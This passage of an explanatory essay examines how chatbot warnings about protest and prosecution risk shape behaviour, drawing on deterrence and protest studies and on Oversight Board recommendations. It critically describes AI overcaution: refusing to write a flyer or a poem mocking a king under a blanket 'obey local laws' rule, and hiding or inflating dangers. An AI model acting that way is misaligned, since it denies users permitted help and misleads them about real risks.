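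Accounts of police violence can also provoke people. Curtice and Behlendorf argue in *Street-level Repression* that police repression reduces support for the police and increases dissent, depending on how close people are to the violence and whether they support the ruling party. They found evidence of this backlash in a survey experiment with 1,920 Ugandans. A vivid warning could therefore frighten one user and make another more determined to attend a protest, so counting the alarming words in an answer won't show its effect on turnout.

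Stories about punishment may influence many more people than punishment itself does. According to *Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012), official penalties, jail and physical attacks reach well under 1% of journalists and lawyers in China. Stern and Hassid explain the caution of the rest by "control parables", stories about people who went too far that teach listeners why certain acts are dangerous or impossible. The stories are partly speculative because the authorities seldom explain exactly what the limits are.

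If a chatbot warns a user by describing one famous arrest and doesn't mention how many people did the same thing safely, the user has to guess the probability of arrest. Models also learn from text in which people retell such stories, so they may repeat a lesson that was already exaggerated.

The low punishment rate doesn't prove that Chinese journalists are too afraid, though. Suppose the state punishes 0.5% of journalists in a year, but only 2% publish anything it forbids. If all the punishments fall on that 2%, their risk is 25%. The rate for the whole profession is low partly because most journalists avoid forbidden stories, so a model that quoted it to someone about to publish one would badly understate their risk.

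### What people believe without a warning

The harm a bad warning does also depends on what the user would have believed without it. A chatbot that gave no warning would do little harm if people already had a good idea of the risk, but evidence from ordinary crime suggests that many don't.

For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck, Sever and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States by telephone. They asked how likely, severe and swift punishment was for murder, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, then compared the answers with actual punishment in each county. Of 20 estimates of the link between perceived and actual punishment, 17 were not significantly different from zero. In two, people perceived more punishment where there was more of it, and in one they perceived less. With 20 tests at the usual threshold, about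 one would be significant by chance.

Experience of crime didn't seem to help either. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*, criminals and non-criminals did not differ in the risks they perceived.

*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes a disagreement among criminologists about what this weak link means. Some treat it as a challenge to deterrence theory, while others consider it misleading and uninformative. The article seeks a middle position using "coherent arbitrariness", the idea from behavioural economics that people may start from an arbitrary number but still make consistent comparisons. For instance, they may rate punishment for murder as more certain than punishment for burglary.

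If people judge political risks in the same way, the first number they see could strongly influence their later estimates. For some users, that number will come from a chatbot. An exaggerated figure could do lasting harm, but an accurate one could be more useful than the user's own guess. The evidence is indirect because it concerns murder and burglary rather than political acts, and Kleck and colleagues' comparison can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger. It does weaken the idea that models could avoid responsibility by never mentioning risk, because users would then rely on their own guesses.

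### Warnings that make themselves true

A warning about a march can change the risk it describes. Suppose the police have enough officers and vans to arrest 50 people. If 10,000 people march, each faces an average risk of 0.5%. If 1,000 march, the risk is 5%. If a chatbot tells all 10,000 that the risk is 5%, 9,000 stay home, and the police arrest 50 of the remaining 1,000, the warning is accurate because it kept people away.

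A calibration test would give this warning a perfect score, because so many people stayed away that those who marched did face the risk it stated. Without the warning, the march would have been larger and the risk a tenth as high. A forecast of 0.5% would also have come true if everyone had believed it and marched, so calibration can't determine which forecast the model should have given.

The result depends on how the police respond to crowds of different sizes.

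| Police response | Risk with 10,000 marchers | Risk with 1,000 marchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 arrests whatever the turnout | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% of marchers arrested whatever the turnout | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 arrests at the large march, 50 at the small one | 10% | 5% |

A marcher's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows only if arrests increase more slowly than the number of marchers. In the last row, a warning that keeps people at home makes the march safer for those who still go. Large crowds did not reliably protect protesters in Iran in January 2026, when security forces killed thousands of people although millions had turned out. The Central Asian protests in the Oxus Society's analysis also don't fit the first row, since arrests there rose with crowd size.

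Even with a fixed number of arrests, a few warnings won't change the risk much. If a tenth of the 10,000 people ask a chatbot and all of them stay home, the risk for the 9,000 who still march rises from 0.5% to 0.56%. Warnings can raise the risk to the level they predict only if a large share of potential marchers get similar advice and follow it, or if the absence of those who stay home discourages others.

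*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how people respond to news about other people's plans. A week before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, students at a Hong Kong university reported whether they planned to go and how many of the other students in the study they thought would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of them the true share who planned to attend, 17%. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

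The information led students who had guessed too low to raise their estimate of how many others would actually attend by about 4.5 percentage points, and made them less likely to go themselves. It led those who had guessed too high to lower their estimate by about 9.5 points, and made them more likely to go. Both changes in attendance were statistically significant.

Safety in numbers would predict the opposite. Cantoni and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Students may have felt less needed when they expected a large crowd. They also believed a larger protest was more likely to succeed but more likely to bring a violent crackdown. Joining a small protest may also signal stronger commitment, which could appeal to people who want to show where they stand.

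A march can be more likely to face a crackdown and still be safer for each person in it. Suppose the chance of a crackdown is 5% for a march of 1,000 people and 10% for a march of 10,000, and police arrest 50 people in any crackdown. Each marcher's risk of arrest is then 0.25% at the small march and 0.05% at the large one. Someone who considered only the chance of a crackdown would wrongly conclude that the small march was safer.

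If marchers elsewhere behave like the Hong Kong students, some of the turnout lost to chatbot warnings will be recovered, because a few people will decide to march when they hear that the crowd will be small. But fear could also spread. In a model of regime change that Young helped to build, fear can make people more pessimistic about whether others will take part. If people will march only alongside many others, each person who drops out makes the next more likely to do so.

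Cantoni and colleagues don't claim that their result applies everywhere. The march was part of a long-running movement in a city that then protected basic rights of association and expression. They think people may be more likely to follow others in a one-off protest that will end with either the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement. The experiment also relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched. Separate tests suggested that the students answered honestly about most sensitive political views. Many hid their support for violence, but the march was peaceful.

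### Whether chatbot warnings change behaviour

None of these experiments used a warning from a chatbot, so they can't show how many people such warnings keep at home. A direct answer to "Is it safe to go?" may have more influence than a slightly gloomy tone in unrelated conversations, because the user has raised the subject and is paying attention. Someone already worried about arrest may need little persuasion to stay at home. But people can accept a chatbot's argument without acting on it.

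A direct test could follow the Hong Kong design. Researchers would recruit people considering joining a lawful march and have each ask a chatbot about the danger. The chatbot's answer would be randomly assigned to contain a numerical risk with its source, a vague statement that arrests are possible, or only practical information about the march. The researchers would then ask people what risk they believed they faced and, after the march, whether they had gone and what precautions they had taken.

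Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in attendance from 50% to 45%. It would also have to take place where the march was fairly safe, since withholding a warning from people in serious danger would be unethical, so the results might not apply to the places where warnings matter most.

A refusal can affect what users do even if it doesn't convince them that there is any danger. If a model won't write a flyer, the user has to write it alone or find another tool. This is a small obstacle for an experienced organiser, but it could be enough to stop someone who was unsure how to begin.

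### Developers' rules and the Board's recommendations

Developers' published principles differ. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", while xAI aims to "maximize" user control. Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude both refer to human rights. Yet all six companies whose models the Board tested tell their users not to break local laws.

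That last rule can conflict with the others when the law punishes peaceful criticism. A model that applied it strictly would refuse to help with a poem mocking the Thai king, no matter how small the chance of prosecution. Under the decision rule, the law would be one reason *p* might be high, and the person who bears the risk would make the choice.

Even-handedness is a good reason for a model not to recommend a party, but a model can report how many people police arrested at a march without taking sides, because that number is a matter of fact. Respect for user control also favors accurate reporting, because people can't make a real choice about a risk that a model hides or inflates. Complying with every request isn't enough. Someone who gets exactly the flyer they asked for, but no mention of a likely prison sentence, has little control over the danger.

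The Board bases its recommendations on international human rights law. It cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for ways to honour those rights when they face conflicting requirements. It wants developers to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training to release and afterwards. It also wants them to adopt public policies for handling demands that violate human rights standards, and to check at every stage whether models are accidentally learning to copy restrictive laws.

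The Board wants users to see notices that cover company policies, formal government requests and informal pressure as well as laws. After an earlier recommendation from the Board, Meta began a similar practice on social media, telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. Some platforms also block a post only in the country where it is illegal. A chatbot could similarly limit a warning about Thai law to people who are in Thailand or plan to travel there.

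The Board also wants developers to explain their approach to safety to the companies and governments that build products on their models. Those customers may find it hard to remove a restriction built into the model, so one developer's excessive caution could affect many products.

These recommendations deal mainly with censorship, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that gives badly calibrated warnings. The Board doesn't ask developers to test whether the dangers their models describe match the number of people punished. Developers could publish such tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and safeguards, where the Board already wants them to explain how they reduce risks. For each country tested, a card could give the model's estimate, the counted rate with its range, and the date of the evidence. A company building an app for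 activists could then see where the model exaggerates or misses the danger.
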